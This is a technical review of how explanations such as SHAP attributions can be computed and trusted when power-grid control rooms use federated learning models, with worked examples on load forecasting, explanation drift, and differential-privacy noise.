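# Explaining and overriding federated learning models in power-grid control rooms

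## Dispatchers, federated learning and the decisions where they meet

A dispatcher is the control-room operator who monitors a power grid and orders switching, generation changes or load shedding. Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several data holders, who exchange model updates but keep their data to themselves. Utilities can use it to train a shared model, for example to forecast electricity demand, and send the model's output to a control room. The dispatcher then has to decide whether to act on output from a model that may have learned mostly from other companies' records, which nobody in the room can see.

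Two largely separate bodies of research bear on dispatchers' use of federated models. In one, researchers compute explanations for federated models and test them on data, without involving operators. In the other, they observe operators using non-federated decision-support tools (software that analyses the grid and proposes actions but leaves the decision to the dispatcher). No published trial is known to have combined the two, so applying a finding from either one to a dispatcher using a federated model requires further argument.

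### What a dispatcher decides

Dispatchers on the high-voltage grid work for a transmission system operator (TSO), the company that runs it. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe the work from the viewpoint of the French TSO RTE. Dispatchers steer the flows on the lines, make room for planned maintenance outages and, most importantly, prevent blackouts. They can reroute power by changing which lines connect where, adjust how much some power plants produce, limit consumption by a few percent, or use batteries. Which of these actions helps depends on the state of the grid at the time. Dispatchers mostly choose an action from experience and check it in a simulator before ordering it. In 2020 they had few tools that suggested actions.

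They cannot wait for a line to overload, because of N-1 security, the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single element. Take two parallel lines, each able to carry 100 MW and each carrying 60. Nothing exceeds its limit. But if one line fails, its 60 MW shift to the other, which then carries 120, so the grid is already in breach of the rule. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, write the condition as

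$$f_e^{\max} = \max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} |f_e^{(o)}| \le \bar{f}_e \quad \text{for every line } e,$$

where $f_e^{(o)}$ is the flow on line $e$ after outage $o$ and $\bar{f}_e$ is the line's limit. Congestion means that some line fails this test. They measure it by adding up the excess over all lines, which gives 40 MW in the small example (20 for each line). One of their two real test grids has 1,526 branches and 752 outage cases, so a full check of a single moment compares more than a million flows with their limits.

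A remedial action is a change to the grid or to generation that removes or prevents an overload. The TSO can do this cheaply by switching, which means disconnecting a line or splitting a substation into two electrically separate halves to redistribute the power flow. Redispatch, in which the TSO has some plants produce less and others more, is expensive. Westerbeck and colleagues put the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024. The cost arises partly because European power trading ignores line limits inside a price zone, so the TSO has to correct the resulting overloads.

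A dispatcher should sometimes choose a remedial action other than the best-scoring one. On the second test grid, which started with 2,637 MW of overload, the best solution that Westerbeck and colleagues found cut this to 905 MW with two line disconnections and two substation splits. Another reached 918 MW with the two disconnections alone. The 13 MW difference barely exceeds the usual forecast error, and every extra switching step adds risk, so the researchers expect dispatchers to prefer the simpler plan in practice. The software also omits short-circuit and dynamic-stability checks, so the people reviewing its proposals have to do them.

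The room for such judgement depends on the timeframe. The day before, once the market has settled who will generate, planners at the TSO forecast congestion and look for switching measures. Choosing these by hand typically takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and Belgian planners aim for under 30. Westerbeck and colleagues conclude that a tool has to deliver results within 15 minutes to leave time for review. For the day itself, known as the intraday timeframe, Marot and colleagues describe forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours, with a lot of manual entry and simulation.

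In real time, dispatchers can use only measures that act fast enough. Switching is quick, but starting up generation can take hours, so a dispatcher who may need a plant in the evening has to call for it in the afternoon, based on a forecast. A 60 MW error that planners could absorb the day before is much harder to deal with when only switching, a battery or load shedding can still correct it.

### Why the data stay apart

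A forecasting model for a region would presumably do better with all of the region's data, but the holders of those data have reasons not to share them. The most obvious is household privacy. Zhang, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Smart Grid*, point out that consumption data can show when people are at home and which appliances they own, which could help a burglar. Owners of small generators fear that an attacker could use their data to learn the details of their equipment and manipulate it unnoticed, and some do not trust the utility that runs the control centre. Privacy is a fairly new concern for grid companies. According to *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, it mattered little to grid operation until customers came to own so much of the equipment.

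The usual reasons for using federated learning between utilities are that operating data is sensitive and that utilities must comply with regulation. *Synergies between Federated Foundation Models and Smart Power Grids* (2025) gives these two reasons, and *Federated Learning for Power Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a review that has not been peer reviewed, adds data sovereignty rules. The privacy case looks weakest for substations that belong to one company, which may already have access to all their data. Federated learning is more likely to help there by reducing the traffic and computing that a central system has to handle.

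### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure is federated averaging. It involves clients (the participants, such as utilities, substations or household meters) and an aggregator, the server that combines their updates. One round goes like this:

1. The aggregator sends the current shared model to the clients taking part.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own records.
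3. Each client sends back the changed parameters. The records stay where they are.
4. The aggregator averages the parameters, giving more weight to clients with more records, and the result is the new shared model.

The rounds repeat until the model stops improving or is accurate enough. In the notation of *Federated Learning for Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, client $i$ starts round $t$ from the shared parameters $w^t$ and takes $K$ steps of the form

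$$w_i^{t,k+1} = w_i^{t,k} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w_i^{t,k}; \xi_i^{t,k}),$$

each of which moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error $\ell$ on a sample $\xi$ of the client's own data, with $\eta$ setting the step size. The aggregator then computes

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j} \, w_i^{t,K},$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n_i$ is the number of records that client $i$ holds.

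Suppose three utilities use this to fit about the simplest forecast there is, a single number for how many megawatts of load each extra degree adds on a summer day. The first utility has 1,000 records and finds 10 MW per degree. The second has 3,000 records and finds 20, and the third has 6,000 and finds 30. The aggregator gets

$$\frac{1{,}000 \cdot 10 + 3{,}000 \cdot 20 + 6{,}000 \cdot 30}{10{,}000} = 25 \text{ MW per degree.}$$

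The shared model's value of 25 MW per degree differs by 5 from the values of the two larger utilities and by 15 from the value of the smallest. If the day is 4 degrees hotter than normal, the smallest utility's own records imply 40 MW of extra load, while the shared model predicts 100 MW. A dispatcher there who relied on the shared model would prepare for 60 MW too much load.

The system is working as intended, because the shared value is a sensible compromise across all 10,000 records and the smallest utility holds only a tenth of them. More training rounds would not help, because if each utility refits the number to its own data, the next average is 25 again. The weights could be chosen differently. Zhang and colleagues weight every client equally in the training objective, but an equal-weight average here would be 20, still twice the smallest utility's own value. In practice a modeller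 would probably first divide each utility's load by its peak, which removes any part of the gap due to size, but a region with little air conditioning would still respond to heat differently from a region with a lot of it.

Data of this sort are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the clients' records follow different distributions, as the loads of different regions do. Zhang and colleagues warn that such data can bias the shared model towards particular participants, which is a practical problem in grid work. *Electrical Load Forecasting in Smart Grid* (2025) attributes the weakness of existing federated load forecasts to differences between household meters, and proposes a personalised method in which clients do not all end up with the same model. Ghosh and Mittal (2025) predicted maintenance needs in substations of different utilities and got their best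 result from FedBN, a variant that leaves each client its own normalisation layers. It reached an F-score of 0.88, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Personalisation would help the smallest utility in the example, but it also means that two control rooms in the same federation may get different outputs from the same inputs.

### Whose model it is, and whether anyone can read it

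The three utilities form a federation of companies, known as cross-silo. It has few clients, each with a lot of data. *Federated Learning for Power Cyber-Physical Systems* gives regional TSOs, or the divisions of one utility, as examples of such clients. In a federation of devices, known as cross-device, the clients are smart meters, grid sensors or the controllers of small generators. There may be a great many of them, each with little bandwidth. In the setup that Zhang and colleagues describe, the aggregator picks a random subset of clients for each round.

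For a control room, the main difference is what it can check. If the dispatcher's own company is a client, its engineers can compare the shared model with their own records, and those at the smallest utility would find the gap between 25 and 10 in an afternoon. If the clients are household meters, the utility may well run the aggregator, but it has no household records to check the model against.

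The load-per-degree model is interpretable because it consists of one number, and a dispatcher can work out any of its forecasts by hand. This is not practical for a neural network with many thousands of parameters, so it needs a second method to explain its outputs. SHAP, for example, computes how much each input contributed to one output. Such an explanation can misdescribe the network, a risk that does not arise with the load-per-degree model because it needs no separate explanation. But understanding a model does not tell a dispatcher where it came from. The dispatcher at the smallest utility can understand "25 MW per degree" without knowing that the local records indicate a figure of 10.

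### Proposed uses, and which have left simulation

Load forecasting is perhaps the most natural use, with either utilities or household meters as clients. The forecast usually goes into the N-1 calculation, and the dispatcher sees only a predicted overload on the screen. Anomaly detection covers line faults, cyberattacks and electricity theft, and would reach the dispatcher as an alarm. A third use is coordinating small generators, batteries, electric vehicles and microgrids (local networks that can run on their own), where the dispatcher would see a schedule or an amount of power on offer. In stability control, a federated controller would adjust voltage or frequency itself, too fast for anyone to approve each step. Zhang and colleagues list further uses in all parts of the grid, including wind and solar forecasting, voltage control and calculating optimal power flows.

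Very little of this work has been tested outside simulation. *Electrical Load Forecasting Over Multihop Smart Metering Networks With Federated Learning* reports extensive simulations on real-world datasets, and it is common in the field to use data from real meters but simulate the federation in software. In *CF-PV*, Mehran, Dorfinger and colleagues (2025) compared central and federated forecasting of household solar power on real data and described the adoption of federated learning in that area as limited. Ghosh and Mittal, in their work on substations, present deployment as something their method makes possible. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* comes closest to practice, but its starting point is that hardly anyone had investigated whether the approach is feasible for grids.

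Some reviews sound more optimistic. *Federated Learning for Power Cyber-Physical Systems* describes "real-world applications" in load forecasting, intrusion detection, vehicle charging and microgrid control, but as evidence of feasibility rather than routine use. Its case study is a hypothetical attack in which three compromised clients push a shared load forecast too low at peak hours. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a significant gap between federated-learning research and its practical application in grids. No public report has turned up of a utility or TSO whose dispatchers receive a federated model's output in live operation. An unannounced pilot is possible, and a federated forecast inside a vendor's product would be hard to detect from outside.

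### AI of any kind in control rooms

AI that is not federated is further along, mostly in supporting roles. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, grid companies in the United States and elsewhere have begun to use it to monitor lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, selected five uses for their maturity and industry interest: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. In late 2022 and early 2023, its working group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators (companies that run transmission or distribution grids). The survey predates most of the tools that now propose actions to dispatchers.

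The clearest case of such a tool is GridOptions, which the TSO TenneT introduced for part of the Dutch grid. It recommends remedial actions against congestion up to 24 hours ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that it covered only eight substations, and that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. The first paper places the tool in intraday work, while the second says its long computing time restricts it to the day ahead. Given the 24-hour horizon, both may be describing the same use, but neither describes a tool that advises a dispatcher minute by minute.

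Most other examples are plans or tests. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes a potential use of machine learning, decision support that "can assist" ERCOT's operators. Planners at two European TSOs are trialling the switching software of Westerbeck and colleagues, which counts as AI only in a broad sense because it is an evolutionary search that learns nothing from past data. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them on grid operation. The trade magazine POWER reported that nearly all were Phase I awards, meant to show whether an approach works at all. One of them, led by Siemens Energy with partners including the Orlando Utilities Commission, is to produce a prototype that ranks switching options by risk, technical constraints and operator preferences.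 A person is to review every recommendation before anyone acts on it.

Uneven adoption of AI may also make the grid perform worse. RAND describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gradually increased the number of grid operators with AI. The performance of the whole grid began to decline because operators without AI struggled to interpret the unexpected actions of operators with it. The simulated agents were not dispatchers, but neighbouring control rooms do act on one interconnected grid, and they will not all get such tools in the same year.

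Utilities and regulators are still working out how to vet AI systems. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry research body, has started an initiative to help utilities judge whether an AI application is ready for operational use. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* counts more than 25 founding members, including large US grid companies such as PJM and MISO. In September 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reported a warning from regulators that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists outputs that nobody can audit among the obstacles to wider use, and quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what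 it did and why. This would be even harder with a federated model, because the utility has never held some of the records the model learned from.

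## Computing an explanation for a federated model

SHAP explains a model's output by giving each input a number, called its attribution. It computes attributions by comparing the case with a set of reference cases, called the background data. In a federation, no participant holds all the background data. Researchers have proposed several solutions, but so far have tested them only on data, not with operators.

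### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payout among the players who earned it. In a load forecast the players are the inputs, and the payout is the gap between today's forecast and a typical one. What one input adds can depend on which others are already present, so the rule averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

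$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them without input $j$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the forecast when $j$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$.

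A forecasting model cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps from the background data $B$:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\text{rest}})$$

SHAP sets the inputs in $S$ to today's values and the rest to the values of a background case $b$, then averages the forecasts over all background cases.

Suppose a model has two inputs, temperature and type of day, and SHAP compares its forecasts with a single background case, a mild Sunday with a forecast of 1,000 MW. Today is a hot working day, and the forecast is 1,400 MW. The model forecasts 1,100 MW for a hot Sunday and 1,200 MW for a mild working day. Heat therefore adds 100 MW if it is changed first and 200 MW if it is changed after the type of day, perhaps because offices run their cooling. Its attribution is the average, 150 MW. The working day adds 200 or 300 MW, depending on the order, so its attribution is 250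 MW. The two attributions add up to the 400 MW difference between today's forecast and the background case, as SHAP attributions always do. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million groups of inputs to evaluate, so in practice the software estimates the attributions from a sample.

### One forecast, three explanations

For a linear model, the formula reduces to the input's coefficient times the input's difference from its background average. Suppose two utilities share a model that predicts 500 MW plus 25 MW per degree, and today's temperature is 35 degrees. The average temperature is 30 degrees in the warm utility's records and 15 degrees in the cool utility's records.

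| Background data | Average temperature | Average forecast (MW) | Attribution to temperature (MW) | Today's forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm utility | 30 | 1,250 | 125 | 1,375 |
| Cool utility | 15 | 875 | 500 | 1,375 |
| Both, equally weighted | 22.5 | 1,062.5 | 312.5 | 1,375 |

The model, the weather and the forecast are the same in every row, and all three attributions are correct. They differ because each uses a different normal day as its reference. A dispatcher at the warm utility probably wants the 125 MW figure, which is the extra load compared with the days this control room is used to. An engineer comparing forecasts across the federation needs one reference for all utilities. The pooled figure provides one, but its reference is a 22.5-degree day, which may be unusual at both utilities.

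Explanation drift occurs when clients obtain different explanations for the same prediction. In this example, the drift comes entirely from the background data.

With a centrally trained model, an engineer would draw the background data from the training records. *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, by Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, describes why this fails in a federation, where the server has the model but no records and each client has only its own records.

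The aggregator can still recover the pooled attribution by averaging the attributions that the two utilities compute themselves, which gives (125 + 500) / 2 = 312.5 MW. This works for any model, linear or not, because $v(S)$ in the formula above is an average over background cases, and the Shapley value only adds and subtracts such averages. The attribution for a combined background is therefore the weighted average of the attributions for its parts. The result depends on the weights, so temperature would get 406.25 MW if the cool utility held 3,000 of 4,000 records and the aggregator weighted by records.

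If every client uses the same model and computes SHAP exactly, averaging the clients' attributions gives the pooled result. In practice, clients estimate their attributions, often from a few dozen background cases, so the average only approximates the pooled result. Every client also needs the case being explained, so a utility would have to send its current operating data to the other companies each time a dispatcher asked for an explanation. Someone also has to decide which reference the dispatcher needs.

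### Does federated training itself change the explanation?

Even with identical background data, a federated model might rely on different inputs than a model trained on everyone's pooled records. Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues (2024) searched the literature up to April 2023 for evidence on this in *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found 37 studies that combined federated learning with explanations or interpretable models, only one of which had measured how federation affects the explanations.

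The models in that study predicted the length of taxi trips. The clients' local models ranked the inputs differently, but the aggregated attributions agreed with those of a centrally trained model. This is mildly encouraging for load forecasting, which also uses time series, although it is one study of one task. In preliminary work on predicting stroke outcomes, which the review cites as background, explanations of federated and central models differed.

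The review also reports that aggregation dilutes patterns specific to single clients. This finding comes from a study of cyberattack detection in cloud systems, in which researchers averaged attention weights (the network's internal weighting of log entries) across clients. The result was more general but could lose these patterns. Attention weights are not SHAP attributions, so the finding does not carry over directly. But the loss comes from averaging, and the 312.5 MW in the table has the same weakness because it describes neither utility's normal day.

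Two later projects measured somewhat different things. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, measured how far clients' explanations differ from a common reference. Bonsignori and colleagues compared explanations of the same federated model computed with split and pooled background data, so their results show the effect of splitting the background data but not the effect of federated training.

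### What a fidelity test checks

Fidelity tests check whether an explanation describes the model correctly, by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, step by step, and the score is the model's average confidence across the steps. In an insertion test, they start with an empty case, add those inputs back, and calculate the score in the same way. If the explanation has found the inputs that matter, confidence drops early in the deletion test and rises early in the insertion test, which gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

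Bosso, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Power Grid Fault Detection*, applied a related test to a grid model. The model was not federated, and no operators took part. It locates short circuits from voltage measurements, and the researchers trained it on simulated faults. An explanation marks the ten connections in the grid that supposedly decided the prediction. They then computed two scores over $N$ cases:

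$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl(\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{without marked part}} = \hat{y}_i\bigr), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl(\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{marked part only}} = \hat{y}_i\bigr)$$

Fidelity+ is the share of cases in which the prediction changes when the marked part is removed. A value near 1 means the marked part was necessary. Fidelity− is the share of cases in which the prediction changes when only the marked part remains, so a value near 0 means it was sufficient.

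Bosso and colleagues compared seven explanation methods with randomly placed marks. Even on the smallest test grid, with 34 buses (connection points), most gradient-based methods did no better than random. The exception was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one. Explanations were generally less sufficient on two larger grids, although the model still located faults well on them. A dispatcher who saw ten highlighted lines on a grid map could not tell from the map whether the explanation method did better than random.

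Passing such a test is only limited evidence, because removing inputs often creates cases the model never met in training, such as a grid with most of its lines missing. The model's output in these cases may be a poor guide to how it behaves in normal operation. SHAP has a similar problem, because it may combine today's temperature of 35 degrees with the daylight and humidity of a January evening.

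A more important limit for a control room is that fidelity tests compare the explanation with the model, not with the grid. In the earlier averaging example, an explanation that attributes 25 MW per degree to heat matches the shared model exactly, so it would pass any fidelity test, even at the smallest utility, where the recorded effect is 10 MW per degree.

The tests also don't measure whether people understand the explanations. An explanation can match the model exactly and still confuse the person who has to use it, and only a study with people can show whether it does. Neither Wasif and colleagues nor Bonsignori and colleagues ran such a study, and both list it as future work.

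### xFedAlign: training explanations to agree

xFedAlign, the method of Wasif and colleagues, reduces drift by adjusting the clients' explanations during training. It handles only classification so far. It could therefore explain a model that predicts whether a line will overload, but not a load forecast in megawatts, for which the researchers plan an extension. It works like this:

1. The clients train the shared model by federated averaging, as usual.
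2. Every second round, each client fits a surrogate, a small model that learns to reproduce the shared model's outputs on the client's own records.
3. The client applies Integrated Gradients to the surrogate, turns the attributions into shares that add up to 1, and averages them over its records for each class (for example "overload" and "no overload").
4. It keeps only the *k* largest shares, compresses them, adds a little noise for privacy and sends them to the aggregator. In the main image test *k* was 128 of 784 inputs, which took about 3 kilobytes per round.
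5. For each input, the aggregator takes the median of the clients' values and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the federation's common explanation, which the researchers call the Global Explanation Prior.
6. In the next round, each client adjusts its surrogate to bring its own explanation closer to the common one.

The last step uses a penalty, which for client $i$ is

$$\beta \sum_{c} \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(E_i^{(c)} \,\|\, \Pi^{(c)}\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

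$E_i^{(c)}$ is the client's average explanation for class $c$, $\Pi^{(c)}$ is the common explanation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 if two explanations are identical and about 0.69 if they have no inputs in common. Wasif and colleagues also use the JSD, averaged over clients and classes, to measure drift.

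Integrated Gradients starts from zero at every client, so all clients share one reference. In the temperature example, a zero reference would give 25 × 35 = 875 MW at both utilities. This removes the disagreement, but the reference is a day that neither utility may ever see. Turning attributions into shares also discards their size and sign. A dispatcher could learn that temperature accounts for 60% of an explanation, but not whether it made the overload more or less likely.

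The researchers tested the method with eight simulated clients on public image, text and tabular data, none of it from power grids. The results below are for non-IID splits, in which the clients hold very different mixtures of classes. "Alone" means each client explains the model without coordination.

| Data set | Drift: alone | Drift: xFedAlign | Deletion: alone | Deletion: xFedAlign | Insertion: alone | Insertion: xFedAlign |
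|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.337 | 0.170 | 0.737 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.293 | 0.327 |
| AG News (text) | 0.263 | 0.166 | 0.282 | 0.263 | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| IMDb (text) | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.512 | 0.485 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| UCI Adult (tabular) | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.733 | 0.609 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| German Credit (tabular) | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 | 0.627 |

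Drift fell on all six data sets, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10, and fidelity mostly improved. On a separate credit-card fraud data set, drift was slightly lower when clients computed explanations alone (0.0014) than with xFedAlign (0.0018).

There are two reasons to discount these drift figures somewhat. First, each method's drift is the distance to its own reference. For xFedAlign, this is the common explanation that the clients train their surrogates to match, while for clients explaining alone it is the plain average of their explanations. Second, the alignment penalty seems to reduce drift less than the comparison suggests. When the researchers switched off the penalty alone on MNIST, drift rose only from 0.084 to 0.093. They call the penalty the main driver of consistency, but the privacy noise had a larger effect in the same set of tests.

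The penalty does not change the shared model, so xFedAlign should be about as accurate as plain federated averaging. Both reached 93% on MNIST, but on the non-IID split of IMDb, xFedAlign reached 70% and plain averaging 55%. Something other than the penalty may have differed between the runs.

### When agreement hides a regional difference

Suppose three utilities share a model that predicts overloads, and their average explanations for the class "overload" look like this:

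| | Temperature | Hour of day | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland utility | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| City utility | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Coastal utility | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Common explanation (median) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On the coast, wind farms load the lines, so wind dominates the explanation there. The median does not reflect this and happens to equal the city's explanation. xFedAlign would then push the coastal surrogate towards temperature. Taking the median is a sensible defence against a faulty or malicious client, but it also discounts an honest client with unusual conditions.

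An average drift score can easily hide the fact that one utility in three depends mainly on a different input. The coastal utility's divergence from the common explanation is 0.198, the inland utility's is 0.007 and the city's is 0. The average is 0.068, below the 0.076 that xFedAlign achieved on MNIST.

The score also measures more than explanation drift in the strict sense. It compares averages over each client's own records, so two clients can differ because different things happen in their regions. If they share one model and one reference, their exact attributions for the same case would still be identical. Some of the drift that xFedAlign removes may therefore be correct information about a region.

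Whether this alignment does harm depends on how faithful the surrogate remains to the model. In the MNIST test, deletion and insertion scores were almost the same with and without the penalty, which suggests that alignment did not distort the explanations much. But the researchers scored all clients on one central test set, so the average could hide a loss of fidelity at a single unusual client. The risk is greater with personalised models, such as those trained with FedBN, because identical explanations of two different models would be wrong for at least one of them. A cautious utility could keep its unaligned local explanation, compare it with the common one, and investigate any large difference.

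### iFLASH: choosing which clients explain

Bonsignori and colleagues choose among the clients' explanations without changing them. In their method, iFLASH, each client first clusters its records and samples from each cluster to build a compact background set (32 to 40 cases in the experiments). When a user asks for an explanation, the server sends the case to all clients. Each client computes SHAP attributions against its own background set and returns them with a faithfulness score. The server then combines the attributions.

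The faithfulness score also tests fidelity. The client replaces one input at a time with that input's average, records the model's confidence in the original prediction, and checks whether confidence falls most for the inputs with the largest attributions. The score runs from −1 to 1. The researchers tried eight ways of combining explanations. The most successful overall averages the explanations from only the quarter of clients with the highest scores for the case at hand, or three of the twelve clients.

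They tested this on five tabular data sets, again not from grids. In the tests with 12 or 16 clients, choosing the most faithful quarter usually ranked best. On a data set of dried beans, split evenly among 12 clients, its average rank was 1.6 among 11 methods, compared with 8.6 for an explainer with access to all clients' pooled data. The researchers suggest that clients whose records resemble the case explain it better than a mixture of all records can.

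That may be part of the reason, but the comparison favours iFLASH, because iFLASH selects clients using the same kind of score that is then used to evaluate the result. On the bean data, even the best method's average faithfulness was negative. With 70 clients the advantage was less consistent, and at moderate imbalance a plain average ranked first.

If the server chooses clients case by case, the reference can change from one forecast to the next. For example, if it picked the cool utility's explanation at 2 p.m. and the warm utility's at 3 p.m., the attribution to temperature would fall from 500 to 125 MW even though the weather and the forecast stayed the same. The dispatcher might well look for a cause for the drop on the grid.

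A fixed common reference avoids such jumps. In Federated SHAP, which Bonsignori and colleagues compared with iFLASH, the clients build this reference by joint clustering, and the server computes all explanations from it. Federated SHAP did as well as iFLASH on a simple income data set. However, the reference data must go to the server, which Bonsignori and colleagues regard as a privacy risk and a breach of the federated set-up. Federated SHAP may still be the more practical choice for a handful of utilities that can agree on a few dozen reference days that are harmless to share.

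### Models that need no separate explainer

A federation can also train a model that people can read directly, but this can reduce accuracy. The size of the loss varied greatly in tests by Wasif and colleagues. On the non-IID split of MNIST, an interpretable model whose weights serve as the explanation got 45% of the digits right, against 93% for the standard network. On the tabular UCI Adult data, the figures were 79.0% and 79.7%. Load forecasts use temperatures, calendars and past loads, which are more like tabular data than images, so the loss of accuracy there may be moderate. This needs testing on load data, particularly as the comparison covered only classification.

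Federation can also make a readable model harder to read. One study in the review by Lopez-Ramos and colleagues trained models made of fuzzy rules, roughly of the form "if the temperature is high, then the load is X". Each client derived its own rules and the server merged them. The merged model had more rules on average than one trained centrally, so a person has more to check.

With a simple linear model, the control room can avoid the background-data problem by showing the model's coefficient instead of an attribution. The warm and cool utilities get attributions of 125 and 500 MW for the same forecast, but both would see the same coefficient, 25 MW per degree, which does not depend on either utility's average temperature.

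## What privacy protection and tampering do to explanations

An attribution can reveal private data. Suppose a load forecast includes 0.8 MW for every megawatt of yesterday's load. If yesterday's load was 1,200 MW and SHAP attributes 80 MW to this input, anyone who knows the model can work out that the average load in the background data was 1,100 MW. A utility that keeps its load records private may not want to disclose this average with every explanation.

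Model updates can reveal even more. *Differential Privacy Integrated Federated Learning for Power Systems* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the aggregator invents data, computes the update that data would produce, and adjusts the data until the update matches the one a client sent. In the paper's test against plain federated averaging, with clients training on one record at a time, the attacker recovered high-quality copies of the original data.

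Clients can protect their privacy by adding noise to what they share or by hiding who contributed what. Noise makes explanations less reliable, and hiding contributions makes it harder to catch a client that sends false updates. Researchers have tested these effects on data but not with operators.

### Noise and the privacy budget

Differential privacy means adding calibrated noise so that an output reveals little about any one data holder. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ only in the data under protection. A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $Y$ of possible outputs,

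$$\Pr[M(D) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in Y].$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much the protected data can change the likelihood of any result, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the data can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely, so an observer learns little about the data from the result.

A client can protect attributions by adding random numbers from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is $b = \Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget and the sensitivity $\Delta$ is the largest total change the protected data could make to the attributions. If $\Delta$ is 5 MW, the scale is 10 MW for a budget of 0.5 and 3.33 MW for a budget of 1.5.

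Repeated questions use up the budget because the noise averages out. At $b = 10$ MW, the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of 14 MW. Someone who asks 100 times and averages the answers reduces this to 1.4 MW. The basic accounting rule therefore adds up the budgets of all answers, so ten questions at 0.5 use 5. If a utility had set a total limit of 5, a screen that displayed a newly computed explanation every five minutes would reach it in under an hour. Showing a stored answer again uses none of the budget, because it reveals nothing new.

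A privacy budget is also hard to interpret without knowing what it protects. Hiding a single hour of a utility's records takes much less noise than hiding its whole history. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines in 2025 for assessing privacy claims, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could re-identify a person in a database.

### When noise reverses the order

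Suppose the exact attributions are 160 MW for temperature and 150 MW for the hour of day, and each carries independent Laplace noise of scale $b$. The order flips if the noise favours the hour of day by more than 10 MW. The difference between two such noise terms has the density $\frac{1}{4b}(1 + |x|/b)\,e^{-|x|/b}$, and integrating this from 10 MW upwards gives

$$P(\text{flip}) = \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{u}{4}\right)e^{-u}, \qquad u = \frac{10}{b}.$$

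The budgets in the table assume the sensitivity of 5 MW from above.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Noise scale $b$ (MW) | Chance that the order flips | Chance that one attribution is off by more than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 38% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 28% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 3.33 | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

As the privacy budget shrinks, the chance that noise reverses the order of two contributions approaches 50%, and the order becomes meaningless. Contributions that are far apart are much less likely to switch places. In the earlier example, the working day contributed 250 MW and heat 150 MW, and noise of scale 10 MW would reverse their order about once in 7,000 cases.

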